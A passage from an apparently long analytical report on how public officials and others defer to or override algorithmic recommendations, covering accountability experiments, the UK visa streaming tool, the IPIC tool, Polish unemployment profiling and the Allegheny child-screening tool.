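The evidence that accountability helps is limited, however. In a master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two earlier studies of accountability among people working with automation, one by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a small experiment in which 52 undergraduates identified targets in simulated combat, using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Among students who were not accountable, those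 with the less reliable aid made more errors, but among accountable students they did not.

Wilkins also ran an experiment in which 40 people played a simulation game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared with the partner and in each side's score, but not reliably in the combined score or in how ready participants felt to justify their actions. Telling people that nobody is collecting data may also make them take the game less seriously, so the differences can't be attributed entirely to the expected interview.

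Being made accountable seems to influence professionals less than students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes the same association among both students and commercial pilots.

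This association may mean only that conscientious people both check their instruments and feel accountable. The researchers controlled the imposed accountability, so its failure is more informative. Pilots already answer to airlines and regulators and are responsible for their passengers' safety, so an experimenter's demand may have added little. Visa and benefits officers are closer to the pilots in this respect than to the undergraduates. A new review may change their behaviour less than the student experiments would lead an agency to expect, unless it can affect them in ways that existing reviews can't.

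### When the reviewer can see who relied on the machine

The accountable students had to answer for their results. A case system can also show a reviewer how often each person followed the software. Two experiments by the economist David Almog, who also worked on the tennis study, tested what people do when they know a reviewer can see this.

In the larger study, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), Almog hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "oven". Workers answered each image themselves, then saw the recommendation of an AI system that was right 85 percent of the time. If the two differed, they could keep their answer or switch. A human resources specialist would later score everyone, and the scores would influence who got a second job at double the pay. Almog told one group that the specialist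 would see only their final accuracy, and told the others that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

Because workers answered before seeing the recommendation, the experiment measures d directly. When only accuracy was visible, workers switched in 64 percent of the cases where they and the AI disagreed. When their switching was visible too, they switched in about 56 percent, and the share of correct final answers fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent. They were no more selective about when to ignore the AI, and randomly cancelling some of the first group's switches would have lowered accuracy by about as much.

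Almog models the choice with a threshold, much as McLaughlin and Spiess do, except that here the penalty falls on following the recommendation. Let p be the worker's confidence in her first answer. Since the AI is right 85 percent of the time, she maximises her accuracy by switching whenever p is below 0.85. Now suppose she expects the evaluator to hold each switch against her as much as a fraction λ of a wrong answer. She then switches only when

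0.85 − p > λ, which gives p < 0.85 − λ.

The experiment gives a rough idea of λ. Almog rehired some of the workers whose switching had been visible and had them score the profiles of other returning workers. Part of their pay depended on the accuracy of the people they rated highly. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, and each extra percentage point of reliance on the AI lowered it by 0.36 points. A worker who expected the specialist to judge in the same way would use λ = 0.36 and would switch only when her confidence was below 0.49. She would therefore keep her own answer if she thought it had a 60 percent chance of being right, even though the AI's answer had an 85 percent chance.

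The workers had little reason to expect such a penalty. According to their instructions, the specialist would judge them on how accurately they were likely to do the same task again with the same AI. Almog also told some of them that he had assured the specialist of their good record, but this made no difference. Workers often explained that the reassurance raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

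To find out what workers were worried about, Almog let them choose one quality for their public feedback to emphasise. Among workers who did not expect the feedback to report how much they had used the AI, 11.9 percent chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 25.8 percent of those who did. This measure is weaker than the main result because the instructions reminded the second group that heavy use of AI might concern future employers. It shows which quality these workers thought would address that concern, but not whether the concern would have occurred to them without the reminder.

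The effect also appears when career prospects are not at stake. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) gave the same kind of task to 220 people online and paid a bonus that depended only on whether a randomly chosen answer was correct. Everyone had to join a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won the bonus. Half knew that the researcher on the call would also compare how often they had followed the AI with the average. When the AI disagreed with their answer, these participants switched to its answer about 72 percent of the time, compared with about 79 percent for the others. They were also less accurate, with 78.2 percent of answers correct compared with 80.9 percent. Almog estimates that the answers they kept because they expected this review were right only about a quarter of the time.

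The call was a conversation of only a minute or two with a stranger who had no power over the participants. Even so, 42 people in the group whose use of the AI was up for discussion felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 in the other group. The effect seemed to come from participants who were not white, while white participants showed no response, but this was an exploratory comparison in a small sample.

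The visa officer expected her manager to ask why she had departed from the software, while the freelancers expected someone to notice that they had followed it. Both anticipated review, but the first expectation pushes the agreement rate up and the second pushes it down. An official may face both pressures at once if her office demands a reason for each departure but her colleagues look down on people who always click "accept". The agreement rate could then stay steady even though officers follow the software when their own judgment is right and override it when their own judgment is wrong.

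### What social workers report about themselves

Agreement rates don't show why officials follow a system, but interviewers could in principle find out by asking them. Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services about three tools, one American and two British. One of the British tools flagged children on a dashboard when they met set criteria. The American tool gave a risk score that teams discussed at weekly meetings when deciding which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Nine of the 13 described combining the tool's output with their own judgment, which Snow calls "artificing". Ignoring the tool was the next most common approach, and deferring to it was rare.

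Several of the practitioners used the tool as a check on themselves. One would look again at a case if she had decided it needed no response and then saw a risk score of 20, though she might not change her mind. Another said that long experience in social work builds up a tolerance for neglect, which a tool can counteract. This suggests that practitioners can take a tool seriously without giving up their own view, which an agreement rate would not show, whether high or low.

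This evidence has limits. Five of the 13 were not using the tool they discussed, so their answers were about what they would do. Snow classified the rest by how they described their own practice. If social workers share the freelancers' belief that relying on a machine suggests a lack of confidence in one's judgment, they may overstate their independence to an interviewer. Someone who follows the tool to avoid trouble with a manager may also be reluctant to admit it.

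One of Snow's invented cases shows how hard it is to identify a motive, even when talking to practitioners. The tool rates a boy as low risk apart from some poor school attendance. A week earlier, the team closed an almost identical case, and that child turned out to be suffering abuse. Several practitioners said they would treat the new case more cautiously than the tool advised. Snow interprets this as recall bias, in which a vivid recent example distorts judgment, but allows that they may have been sensibly updating their estimate of the risk. They could also have been protecting themselves, because a second missed case in two weeks would be much harder to explain than the first. One practitioner spoke of being "worried", which could mean worried about the child, about the inquiry that would follow, or about both.

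### Which studies change the expectation of review

Some of these studies changed what people expected from a reviewer, and the others measured only how people respond to advice.

| Study | Participants | What differed between groups | Expected review varied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Members of the public, civil servants | Source of the score, teacher's name | No |
| Selten and colleagues | Police officers | Fit with own judgment, explanation | No |
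| Skitka | Students | Presence of an automated aid | No |
| Snow | Children's services practitioners | Nothing (interviews) | No |
| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick | Students | What they had to answer for | Yes |
| Mosier and colleagues | Airline pilots | Whether they had to answer for their performance | Yes |
| Almog, freelancers | Online workers | Whether an evaluator saw their reliance on AI | Yes |
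| Almog, video call | Online participants | Whether a caller discussed their reliance on AI | Yes |

The studies that varied review used students, pilots and people working online, while the studies of civil servants, police officers and social workers did not vary it. None of these experiments gave public employees a recommendation and then changed whether a superior would check their decision. None of them made disagreement with the system trigger the check either, which is the rule the visa officer faces.

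## What happens when only disagreement with the system must be justified or reviewed?

Under disagreement-triggered review, an official must justify a decision, or have someone check it, only if it departs from the system's output. The rule is practical because managers can't reread every file, and a conflict between the official and the software is a reasonable sign that one of them has made a mistake. But the rule doesn't trigger a review when both make the same mistake. It also places a burden on officials who disagree, and the threshold calculation above showed how such a burden can lead them to follow the system's label in doubtful cases. The evidence on how this works in practice comes from British visa offices, British immigration enforcement and Polish job centres.

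### A rating that told managers which decisions to check

The British Home Office began rolling out its "streaming tool" for visa applications in 2015. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) described how two visa centres used it. Bolt was the independent inspector of borders and immigration, and his staff interviewed officers and managers and read about 400 files.

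An assistant typed in each application, and the tool worked through a series of yes/no questions to reach a rating. Green meant low risk, amber meant the evidence was limited or mixed, and red meant the applicant's circumstances made a refusal more likely. The frontline official, an entry clearance officer, then decided whether to grant the visa.

Officers' daily targets depended on the rating. Croydon expected an officer to decide 75 green visit applications in a day, 35 amber or 25 red. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, that allows 6 minutes for a green application, about 13 for an amber and 18 for a red. Part of the extra time was for more checks, such as telephoning an employer or verifying a document. Istanbul's benchmarks were similar, but at the peak in autumn 2016 its officers averaged 137 decisions a day, or just over three minutes each.

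The rating also determined which decisions a manager had to see. An officer who wanted to grant a red application needed a manager's approval. The manager could give it orally but had to justify the decision in a note on the case system. Managers also had to check refusals of green applications before the applicants heard the result. Decisions that matched the rating needed no such check. Managers reviewed some cases for other reasons, such as suspected deception. They were also supposed to sample closed cases at random, but Croydon's managers told the inspectors they had been unable to do any sampling.

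The real rule in Croydon differed from the one in the invented visa office, both in its paperwork and in the decisions it covered. In the invented office, only a grant led to questions. The Croydon rule covered departures in both directions, so it discouraged officers from refusing green applicants as well as from granting visas to red ones.

| Rating | To grant the visa | To refuse it |
|---|---|---|
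| Green | Short note, no copies of documents | Refusal notice, copies, manager's check |
| Amber | Note and copies | Refusal notice and copies |
| Red | Note, copies, manager's approval | Refusal notice and copies |

On a red file, the officer had work to do either way. A refusal required a letter with reasons, and a grant required a manager's approval, though perhaps that added little work if a brief conversation was enough. The difference was much greater on a green file, where a grant took a brief note and a refusal took a letter, photocopying and a manager's time. An officer with six minutes for the file had a strong practical reason to grant the visa, whatever she thought of the rating.

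### How 3,600 disagreements reached five managers

Bolt obtained Croydon's figures for visit visas in January and February 2017. The table uses his percentages and application totals, and multiplying them gives the other numbers.

| Rating | Applications | Granted | Refused | Decisions against the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.36% (about 13,066) | 3.64% (about 494) | 494 refusals |
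| Amber | 3,662 | 81.08% (about 2,969) | 18.92% (about 693) | Not applicable |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.59% (about 3,120) | 51.41% (about 3,301) | 3,120 grants |

The green refusals and red grants add up to about 3,614 decisions that departed from the rating, which is the source of Bolt's figure of "over 3,600". Croydon had five managers to check them, so each had roughly 720 in two months, or about 18 every working day. Settlement applications, from people who wanted to live in Britain, added to this workload. The centre was meant to have eight managers. Two of the five it had were officers on temporary promotion, and some people in management feared they might be reluctant to challenge their colleagues. Bolt thought the workload might explain why managers had not completed other tasks.

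About 86 percent of these checks were on grants to red applicants. Some 13,000 green grants and 3,300 red refusals matched the rating, so they needed no check for disagreeing with it. Bolt found it hard to see how the managers could have had time to look at any of the green grants.

The checks varied in quality. Managers had carried out most of the required reviews in the files that inspectors read, and Bolt concluded that referring higher-risk applications to a manager was an effective safeguard against wrong decisions. In one good review, an officer had refused an applicant who wanted to join a British spouse, partly for lack of evidence that the couple had met. The manager read the applicant's earlier applications, found several visits to the spouse since 2011, and made the officer remove that reason. The refusal stood on other grounds. But most managers used standard wording to record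 their reviews, and many missed obvious errors. One manager looked at a refusal twice without noticing that it still contained unsuitable wording.

Managers also tended to correct small mistakes without telling the officer. One officer who had never had any feedback assumed that all their decisions were correct. Silent correction of this kind can make an official less careful. In January 2017, Istanbul adopted what it called a "zero tolerance" approach, in which managers sent mistakes back to the officers who had made them.

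### Did officers follow the rating to avoid the check?

Officers granted visas to almost half of red applicants, so there is no obvious sign that they were refusing people to avoid their managers. Excluding amber cases, officers departed from the rating about 18 percent of the time, even though every departure needed a manager's attention. Some staff told the inspectors that the rating was usually right but that they understood it was only a guide.

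The settlement figures seem to be even stronger evidence against automatic deference. In the same two months, Croydon granted 72.22 percent of red settlement applications and 62.5 percent of amber ones. If the manager's check had been the main influence, red applications should have been granted less often. But Bolt doesn't give the number of applications, and counts as small as 13 out of 18 and 5 out of 8 would produce these exact percentages, so the gap could be due to chance. Some people refused settlement could also appeal, so an officer who feared review had reasons to worry about refusing as well as granting.

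These figures show that officers did not treat red as an order to refuse. They don't show that the rule had no effect, because nobody knows how many red applicants would have received visas without it. Suppose officers working without the rule would have granted 55 percent of the red visit applications. They would then have issued about 3,530 visas instead of 3,120, so the rule would have led to about 410 additional refusals in two months. If they would have granted 48.59 percent anyway, the rule would have led to no additional refusals.

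The gap between red and green refusal rates is no more informative. Officers refused 51 percent of red applicants and under 4 percent of green ones, but a tool that identified risk well would produce such a gap even if no officer worried about a manager's review. A better test would compare similar applicants on either side of the line between amber and red, or decisions at the same office before and after it introduced the check. Croydon came close to a natural test when someone temporarily deleted one question from the tool and some applications that would normally have been green came out amber. Staff remembered the extra work this caused, but the inspection report gives no figures for the outcomes of those applications.

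Bolt was more worried about the green files. He feared that the tool might become a decision-maker in practice through "confirmation bias", meaning that officers might unconsciously fail to look for evidence against the rating, or give it too little weight. This is close to automation bias. The check on departures could separately make the problem worse, because an officer who did notice something wrong in a green file faced more work if she acted on it. A 96 percent grant rate is consistent with both explanations, but also with green applicants being mostly genuine visitors.

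Managers gave officers another reason to stay with the rating. They told the inspectors that the tool was a "work in progress" and the rating only an indication of risk. Later, when the inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to defend those decisions by citing the ratings. An officer who had seen this could reasonably expect her managers to defend a decision that matched the colour on the file.

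Officers who agreed with the system also left less to examine later. Of 40 notes Croydon officers wrote to explain visit visa grants, 25 were incomplete or generic, compared with none of 40 in Istanbul. In 13 cases the officers pasted in nearly the same paragraph, which included the rating and a statement that the evidence supported the application. Croydon staff said local instructions told them to use it, but the Home Office said there were no such instructions. For low-risk grants, the Home Office asked officers only to confirm that they were satisfied. An auditor checking whether an officer had thought about a green file would often have found only the rating and a stock phrase.

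The missing papers affect which mistakes inspectors can find. In their first sample of 310 files, split almost evenly between grants and refusals, the inspectors disputed 11 refusals and 3 grants. Officers may have been too ready to refuse. Wrong refusals may also have been easier to see, because a refusal came with written reasons, while a grant often came with nothing an inspector could test.

In one of the disputed refusals, a delivery driver living in Israel had applied to visit Britain for five days with his wife and son, on a trip that his employer was giving to 700 employees and family members. Home Office staff contacted the employer, who confirmed the details. An officer refused the application anyway, partly because there was no evidence that the employer could afford the trip. After the inspectors objected, the Home Office reversed the refusal, but the group had already travelled.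 The employer then declined to pay for another visit, and the Home Office refused the driver again. Bolt doesn't say how the tool had rated him, so the case doesn't show that a rating misled anyone. If the rating was red, however, it would not have triggered a review of his refusal.

A later inspection by Bolt's office reached a similar view of the tool. EIN's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration calls for greater transparency*, a summary from a British immigration law service, reports that inspectors were confident that officers did not automatically refuse red applications and were comfortable recommending grants after testing the evidence. They were less sure that officers judged every green application on its merits. Staff in Croydon told them that 99.5 percent of green applications were granted, which means officers refused 5 in every thousand, down from about 36 in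 early 2017. The tool may have improved, or the applicants may have changed. Officers may also have stopped looking for reasons to refuse green applicants, and the inspectors noted that managers had little capacity to check.

### A replacement that labels cases as complex

The Home Office suspended the tool on 6 August 2020 as part of its response to a legal challenge, and managers' reviews had little to do with it. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a digital rights group, had brought the challenge in early 2020. *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) explains that the tool's data included nationality, which the two groups argued was unlawful race discrimination. They also argued that the tool contained feedback loops that could lead to further discriminatory decisions.

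Anticipated review could strengthen such a feedback loop. The Home Office updated the ratings with feedback from decision-makers, among other sources. If officers refused some doubtful red-rated applicants only because granting the application meant finding a manager, and those refusals then counted as evidence that similar people were risky, the tool would rate more of them red. There is no evidence that this happened in Croydon, but when a system learns from officials' decisions, those made for convenience are hard to distinguish from those the officials believed were right.

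The replacement sorts applications by difficulty instead of risk. In its first version, staff read each form and looked for four things:

- recent travel to Britain or Ireland, or residence in certain European countries, within the past five years
- a trip costing no more than 10 percent of the applicant's stated annual income
- two years of employment or self-employment by the applicant or a financial sponsor
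- a planned stay of less than a month

An application with at least three of these was "non-complex" and went to a junior official. The rest were "complex" and went to an official one grade higher. In October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities that could face closer examination. A minister's authorisation permitted this, as one had under the old tool. From that November a database did some of the sorting.

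Under this design, the label "complex" recommends neither a grant nor a refusal, so an official who grants a complex application hasn't contradicted it, and a manager can't use it to identify decisions that go against the system. Officials may still read "complex" as a warning, especially when it comes with extra checks for some nationalities. Neal found that officials were, overall, deciding applications on their individual merits and weighing the evidence soundly.

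The old tool had at least directed managers to some decisions, even if to too many. Neal found a lack of first-line checking to show whether the new sorting was working, and recommended that the Home Office extend its checks to every operational grade and focus on routing and decision quality. Removing the label that triggers review relieves some of the pressure on officials, but the agency then needs another way to choose which files to read.

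### A reason to reject and none to accept

British immigration caseworkers also use Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that recommends what action to consider next in a person's case. The caseworker accepts or rejects the recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials for the tool through freedom of information requests. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than to change an acceptance.

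A familiar effect of requiring justification or review only for disagreement is that a caseworker with a backlog saves time by agreeing. She also has less time to reverse an acceptance than a rejection. After rejecting a recommendation, she might still change her mind, or a manager might persuade her to accept it. Changes of mind are therefore more likely to turn rejections into acceptances than the reverse, even if officials are equally likely to regret either.

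The Home Office describes the tool differently in its position, quoted in *Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. It says that a member of staff considers each recommendation, that guidance encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones, and that it has no targets for acceptances or rejections. Accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, because the caseworker still has to enter it in the main case system. The Home Office also tests a random sample of the data or rules each year.

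The absence of targets removes one possible pressure, but a required explanation can discourage rejection even without a target. The extra step after an acceptance is a better reply to the objection about design. If entering the action in the main system takes longer than writing a reason for a rejection, a tired caseworker might prefer to reject. Neither the Home Office's statement nor Privacy International's article gives the time each choice takes or the share of recommendations that caseworkers accept, so it is impossible to tell whether the design pushes officials towards agreement, or how strongly.

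The two sides also disagree about what the tool is for. Privacy International points to training materials that mention bail conditions, returns and cases under the scheme for European Union citizens already living in Britain. The Home Office replies that IPIC does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail, and only helps staff choose which case to take forward. The regulator accepted the Home Office's description in its 2024 notice, but it was ruling on whether the Home Office could withhold parts of some documents and did not examine how caseworkers behave.

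Privacy International raised that question more directly in its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, sent to the regulator on 18 August 2025. The complaint covers IPIC and a second tool, used in reviewing the electronic monitoring of migrants. It argues that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that in some cases human review may be so thin that the law should treat the decision as fully automated. Lawyers quoted by Privacy International say that officials sometimes accept IPIC recommendations without giving any reasons, as one would expect from the design. When no reasons are given, a reviewer can't tell from the record whether the official thought about the case.

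The complaint appears to have had no outcome so far, since Privacy International's page on it records none. In June, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported that the regulator faced a threat of legal action over claims that it had ignored thousands of complaints. The regulator reprimanded the Home Office in November 2026, but ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) concerns inaccurate records in a border watch-list system called Helios, not IPIC. In October 2026, Chiusi's *Automated Discrimination* (2026) still listed IPIC among the tools that the Home Office was trying out or using, and called it opaque.

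### Polish caseworkers who rarely said no

Between 2014 and 2019, local job centres in Poland used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. People in Profile I could use job placement and a few other services. Those in Profile II could apply for a much wider range, including training and subsidised work, but faced penalties for not cooperating. People in Profile III had no duty to look for work and almost no access to help. The program based each person's profile on 24 questions. It took eight answers, such as age and education, from existing records, and the caseworker entered the other sixteen during an interview. The program scored each answer from 0 to 8, combined the scores using a hidden formula and recommended a profile.

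Caseworkers made the final choice but had to justify it only if it differed from the system's recommendation. They changed fewer than 4 percent of the recommended profiles.

The tool's accuracy is a poor explanation for so much agreement. The labour ministry had adjusted the formula to put about 20 percent of people in Profile I, 60 percent in Profile II and 20 percent in Profile III. It later changed the shares to 15, 70 and 15. It chose these proportions partly for economic reasons, without statistically analysing what each group needed. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that the tool failed basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions.

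*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) drew on interviews, documents and statistics, and found that caseworkers were reluctant to override the program even though they were critical of it. Their criticism is stronger evidence than an agreement rate that simple trust doesn't explain the low number of overrides. But it doesn't establish that caseworkers held back because they had to justify overrides.

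Caseworkers had other reasons to let a profile stand. Most people fell into the broad middle group, where the caseworker might often have put them anyway. Help was also scarce. In 2011, before the tool, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people took part in any of the programmes that profiles later controlled access to. Moving someone into Profile II gave that person the right to apply, but there might be no money for a place, so an official who disliked a recommendation could still decide that changing it would achieve nothing.

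Some published override rates are lower than 4 percent. They don't necessarily conflict with the "under 4 percent" figure, because it is an upper limit and the ministry evaluated different periods separately, including 2014, 2015 and parts of 2016. When the ministry changed the target shares in 2015, it expected the new formula to affect the classification of more than a tenth of unemployed people, so there is little reason to expect the override rate to have stayed the same. The figures may also differ in whether they count people or profiling interviews. By any of these figures, caseworkers left at least 96 of every 100 recommendations in place.

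### Four influences on whether caseworkers corrected the program

Sztandar-Sztanderska returned to the Polish case in 2025 with a framework for studying how frontline staff oversee automated systems. It identifies factors that affect this oversight, relating to policy, the organisation, professionalism and technology. The table gives an example of each from the Polish job centres, and its last column is an inference about how the example could discourage staff from overriding the system.

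| Kind of factor | Example from Poland | How it could discourage an override |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The government wanted the same assessment everywhere | A correction looks like a return to local discretion |
| Organisation | Job centres had staffing problems and heavy caseloads | Writing a justification delays the next interview |
| Professionalism | Caseworkers differed in how much responsibility they took for the profile | Someone who sees the profile as the computer's decision won't feel obliged to correct it |
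| Technology | The ministry kept the formula secret | It is hard to say what is wrong with a score that nobody can inspect |

According to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, the government presented profiling as a way to standardise assessments across the country and make spending "rational". A caseworker who asked to depart from the result was therefore also departing from the purpose of the policy. The earlier study by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also describes electronic surveillance of caseworkers and how local managers interpreted the policy for their staff.

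The requirement to justify disagreement is only one influence among several, and removing it might change little on its own. A caseworker who no longer had to write a reason, but still had a queue outside the door and a formula she couldn't see, would save a few minutes but have no better grounds for choosing a different profile. The 4 percent is also harder to attribute to any single cause, because all four influences in the framework were present together in the Polish job centres and nobody varied one while holding the others constant.

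### Changing the answers instead of the result

Caseworkers who disagreed with the program could sometimes influence its result instead of overriding it, because they entered sixteen of the answers. One question asked for a person's main reason for registering and allowed only one answer. Many people had more than one reason, because registration brought free health insurance as well as help with finding a job. The program treated an interest in insurance or benefits as a sign that someone was less employable. A caseworker who heard both reasons could choose which to record as the main one, and she had no rule for deciding which was right.

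This makes it difficult to distinguish judgment from manipulation. The caseworker may have recorded a wish for work as the main reason because it was the most accurate summary of what the person said, or because she wanted the person to qualify for training, and the entry would be identical in either case. Because the formula was secret, she also had to guess what effect an answer would have, so her attempts to help could fail or backfire.

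For the caseworker, an adjusted answer has clear advantages over an override. She doesn't have to write a justification, and the system records that she agreed with the recommendation. The formula for the agreement rate given earlier therefore needs another term. As before, a is the share of cases in which the official independently agrees with the system, and d is the share of the remaining cases in which she gives way. Let w be the share of those remaining cases in which she changes the inputs until the system agrees with her. Then

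agreement rate = a + (1 − a) × (d + w).

Suppose caseworkers independently agreed with the program in 80 percent of cases and the recorded agreement rate was 96 percent. They must then have either given way (d) or adjusted the answers (w) in 80 percent of disagreements. If they never adjusted the answers, they gave way in four disagreements out of five. If they adjusted the answers in 30 percent of disagreements, they gave way in only half. The ministry would see 4 percent of profiles overridden in both scenarios, even though caseworkers were much more deferential in the first. How often Polish caseworkers adjusted the answers is unknown, since the practice leaves no separate record.

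Adjusted answers also damage the information that an agency needs to improve its system. Designers can learn from an override with a reason that the formula may have gone wrong for a certain kind of person. An adjusted answer falsely reassures them, because the caseworker seems to agree with the formula and the recorded facts support the result. If review triggered by disagreement pushes officials from overrides towards adjusted answers, fewer disagreements will be visible and the data will become less reliable.

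This may help explain why Croydon's officers appeared so much more independent than Polish caseworkers. The Croydon officers departed from red and green ratings in 18 percent of cases, even though their rule was stricter and required a manager's attention. The tools differed in other ways, and a red rating was a warning about risk rather than a recommended decision. But the work was also divided differently. Polish caseworkers filled in the questionnaire themselves, while in Croydon an assistant entered the application before the officer saw it, so an officer who disagreed with the rating would normally have had to do so openly.

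## Do child protection workers override a risk score when a supervisor must approve?

Workers on the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, generally have to disagree with their software openly. The Polish caseworkers could change an answer to get a different profile, but the Allegheny tool calculates its risk score from records that courts, the jail and other county services already hold. A hotline worker who decides against investigating a high-scoring family needs a supervisor's approval. Even so, the county investigated only about two-thirds of these families in the tool's first year and a half. It is harder to say how many more investigations workers would have decided against if they hadn't needed approval.

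### From a phone call to a default

The process begins when someone, such as a relative, teacher or police officer, reports a concern about a child. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains that state staff then classify the report, and that the county must investigate any report alleging abuse as state law defines it. Most reports allege neglect instead, and a hotline worker, called a screener, recommends whether to investigate them.

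Before August 2016, screeners relied on their own judgment of the call and of the family's history in a large county database. The county could not confirm that they had looked at the database. Screeners now read the allegation and the history, then run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. For each child in the home, the tool predicts how likely a court is to order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. It converts this likelihood into a score from 1 to 20, and the highest score in the household determines what the screener sees.

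| Highest score in the household | What the screener sees | Default | Needed to depart from the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 17, with a child aged 16 or under | "High Risk Protocol", no number | Investigate | A supervisor's explicit approval |
| Below 11, with no child under 12 | "Low Risk Protocol", no number | Don't investigate | No special approval |
| Any other result | The number | None | Not applicable |

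The county has changed the exact cut-offs over time. The approval rule is one-sided, like the one in the invented visa office, so any burden of asking for approval pushes screeners only towards investigating.

The approval requirement may add little burden, because supervisors already reviewed screeners' recommendations before the tool existed. But a supervisor who could once go along with a recommendation to drop a case must now explicitly override a default, which may feel riskier because the child could later come to harm. Screeners don't learn what happened to the families, so the supervisor's response may be the only feedback they get.

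The first version of the tool also predicted whether someone would report the family again. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's human services department explains that later versions dropped this prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The tool still appears to be in use, since Rittenhouse and her co-authors describe its rules in the present tense and call the third version, from 2019, the most recent.

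### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

After the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had made the tool display wrong scores for some families. Certain database queries returned zero instead of the true figure, so a parent with several earlier reports could appear to have none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared each family's displayed score with the correct one, using decisions up to December 2017. Most displayed scores were correct or close to it.

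The fault created a useful natural experiment for distinguishing screeners who follow the score from those who rely on the file. A screener who agrees with a correct score may be following it, or may have reached the same conclusion from the same records. But if the displayed score is wrong, screeners who follow it will tend to make different decisions from those who rely on the file. Researchers could not ethically have created this situation by displaying false scores about real children.

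Overall, screeners moved towards the tool. The county investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after the launch, but among families whose correct score put them in the highest-risk group, the share rose from 58 to 71 percent. A follow-up with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), analysed a different sample of 23,626 reports. In that sample, the share investigated rose from 65 to 77 percent for the highest-risk group and fell from 61 to 49 percent for all other families.

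But screeners followed the tool less when it was wrong. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30 percent of the rest. The additional investigations seem justified, because investigators, who don't see the score, accepted more than half of the families with underestimated scores for services, compared with 15 percent of the others they investigated in that range.

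De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could still see the correct records and had learned to decide without a score. They ask whether people hired after the tool launched would do as well.

However, the errors in the scores were not random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of an error from other facts about the case, and families whose scores were too low turned out to be riskier than even their correct scores implied. Screeners may therefore have responded to an alarming call without noticing anything wrong with the score. If so, their decisions would be weak evidence that people can detect a tool's errors, but would still show that they weren't following the score blindly.

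### When a correction needs approval

Most of this evidence concerns scores that were too low. The approval rule matters when a score is too high, because a screener doesn't need special approval to investigate a low-scoring family. The first study found that the county investigated 66 percent of all families with a displayed flag and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. De-Arteaga and her co-authors found this surprising because dropping these cases required a supervisor's approval.

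The nine-point gap is weak evidence, though, because the follow-up counted only 41 families with a mistaken flag. If the earlier figure is based on about as many families, its margin of error is roughly 15 points in either direction, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

The follow-up also found signs that the flag discouraged corrections. It adjusted for the correct score, the allegations, the month and the individual screener, and found that the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for a family with a mistaken flag as for one with a correct score and no flag. If screeners would have investigated 49 of 100 such families without the flag, they would have investigated about 70 with it. Investigations of mistakenly flagged families were also less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. Fogliato and his co-authors treat this only as a hint that the approval requirement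 caused needless investigations, because the sample was so small and the difference in odds missed their strict cut-off for significance (p = 0.02, against 0.01).

The fault also hid some flags that should have appeared. These cases, in contrast, suggest that the approval rule did not cause most of the rise in investigations. Screeners could drop them without the special approval, yet they investigated them at about the same rate as correctly flagged cases. If the rule had caused most of the rise, hiding the flag should have reversed much of it.

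Again, the two groups differed, because most families with a hidden flag had underestimated scores and such families tended to be riskier. The model allows a fairer comparison. Among highest-risk families with underestimated scores, the odds of an investigation were about 20 percent lower when the flag was missing, which would reduce an investigation rate of 77 percent by about four percentage points. Even this difference may not be due to the approval rule, since families without a flag also tended to have lower scores on the screen.

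### Pressure beyond the approval rule

Workers may feel pressure to follow a score even when they don't need approval to override it. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020), which covers American child welfare, reports that workers were frustrated at being pressured to use algorithms as a way to standardise decisions. Workers who used the tools daily also stressed that they needed to be able to explain them to each other and to policymakers. Only one of the reviewed studies had asked workers about their concerns and needs.

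Saxena and Guha, who studied a child welfare agency for *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), argue that researchers need to observe such agencies directly. Most experiments on people and algorithms use isolated tasks in a laboratory or online, which leaves out the organisational pressures and limited time and resources that shape real decisions.

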